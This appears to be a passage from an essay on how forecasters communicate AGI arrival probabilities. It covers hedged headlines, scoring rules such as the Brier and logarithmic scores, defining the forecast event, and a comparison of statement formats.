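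Jacob Coxon's warning fared a little better. He said AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and at least one headline kept the "could". In *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, Davila Montenegro (2026) feared that people would repeat the warning as a date. He asked editors to keep such qualifiers in headlines and to tell readers whether a probability came from a model or from someone's judgement. Perhaps Coxon's hedge survived because it was one word in a short sentence, whereas Christiano explained his uncertainty at length. Two cases can't establish that, but putting the probability and the date in the same phrase does no harm.

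### Invented precision and excuses for delay

The economist Tim Harford, in the Financial Times in September 2026, doubted that such numbers mean much. He mocked the habit of making up a figure and calling it P(doom), the probability that AI destroys humanity. Hinton had called 10% "not unreasonable" while admitting that nobody knew how to make a sensible estimate. Harford wondered whether swapping these figures was a way of avoiding serious discussion about regulation.

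The lognormal example shows how much of a distribution a forecaster can invent. If sigma were 1.0 instead of 0.8, the median would stay at four years, but the mode would move from early 2029 to mid-2028 and the 90th percentile from early 2038 to 2041. She could not determine which sigma is right from any evidence about AGI. However, the chance of AGI by the end of 2029 would rise only from 36% to 39%. Her claim of "a bit more than a third by the end of 2029" is therefore fairly robust, but her modal year depends on a choice she can hardly defend.

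Harford also describes a big computer maker that carefully forecast the demand for computing power but didn't consider whether customers would want mainframes or laptops. Even a perfect distribution of arrival dates for AGI would leave open who would control it and what it would do. Forecasters can explore those questions in a scenario, which is a good reason to publish one alongside the probabilities.

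A wide range can also excuse delay. A minister who hears "between 2028 and 2038" may plan for 2038 because it is more convenient. The philosopher who proposed broad timelines compared this to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't, because the experts also consider that outcome credible. Delay is harder to justify when a forecast gives a probability for a particular deadline, because the minister has to explain why a one-in-three chance of being too late is acceptable.

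### Scoring a forecast that no outcome refutes

Someone who gives AGI a 36% chance of arriving by the end of 2029 can't be proved wrong by either outcome, but a scoring rule can penalize the forecast based on the probability and what happens. Under the Brier score, the penalty is the square of the difference between the probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A 36% forecast gets a penalty of 0.13 if AGI doesn't arrive by then and 0.41 if it does. A sceptic who said 5% would get less than 0.01 if it doesn't and about 0.90 if it does.

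The Brier score also rewards honesty. If the forecaster believes the probability is 36%, her expected penalty for stating that figure is 0.230. Exaggerating to 60% raises it to 0.288, and giving a cautious 10% raises it to 0.298. Headlines carry no such penalty for exaggeration, so a scoring rule helps only if people look at the scores.

Forecasters who give a very wide range to avoid being wrong can still score badly. Under the logarithmic score, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. If AGI arrived in 2029, the lognormal forecaster, who gave that year 17%, would get a penalty of 1.8. Someone who had spread the probability evenly over a century would have given it 1% and would get a penalty of 4.6. The wide forecast would score better if AGI arrived in 2060, because it gave that year a higher probability.

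A forecast needs a clearly defined event even if a scoring rule is used to grade it. In the discussion of broad timelines, one commenter complained that people could argue for years about whether AI had become able to take over. The philosopher answered that precise definitions have a drawback too. If the milestone is AI that can do 99% of remote jobs, the date may depend on a few jobs that people keep for legal or personal reasons, which have little to do with the danger. "No substantial slowdown" also needs a definition, or a forecaster could dismiss any bad score by saying the condition wasn't met.

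Scoring rules also can't help with extinction, because nobody would be left to score a correct forecast. Harford describes a partial solution from Philip Tetlock, known for testing experts' predictions, who is involved in the Automatic AI Risks Outlook. In this project, AI forecasters estimate the chance of disasters of many sizes, starting with a loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives. The smaller disasters are easier to observe and might reveal something about the larger ones. The AI forecasters put the chance of AI killing around a billion people at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. Even an excellent score on small disasters would only weakly support those figures, because an AI takeover might not resemble a larger version of a billion-pound loss.

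### Formats that the evidence favours

The lognormal forecaster could announce her view in several ways.

| Statement | Likely problem |
|---|---|
| "AGI in 2029" | Looks wrong 64% of the time |
| "Around 2031, but very uncertain" | Vague uncertainty lowers trust, and people remember the year |
| "AGI is likely by 2034" | Readers disagree about what "likely" means |
| "Between mid-2028 and early 2038" | Lets listeners choose a convenient date |
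| "One in five before 2029, even odds before 2031" | Reporters may quote only one half |

The last version has the most support. It gives numbers instead of a vague admission of uncertainty, and each half is still accurate if a reporter quotes it alone. Participants in LeClerc and Joslyn's road-salting experiment also made better decisions when they saw a probability. The forecaster could add a third number, a one-in-ten chance that AGI takes until 2038 or later, to show readers how late it might come. In the discussion of broad timelines, one person suggested giving the median with the 25th and 75th percentiles, since American universities already use those percentiles to report accepted students' test scores. Another thought three numbers would confuse more than 90% of the people he knew.

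A forecaster who describes a probability in words should print the number beside them, as in "unlikely (about 20%) before 2029". The same sentence should state the milestone and any condition, for example "a one-in-five chance of AI that matches top experts before 2029, if nobody slows development". The forecaster can post the full distribution on a dated web page that defines the event, so that others can score it later. A scenario's title can leave out the year, even though its plot needs one.

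Nobody seems to have tested these formats on AGI forecasts. Researchers could give newspaper editors the same forecast in each of the five versions, ask them to write headlines, and then ask readers of those headlines how likely they think AGI is before 2029.
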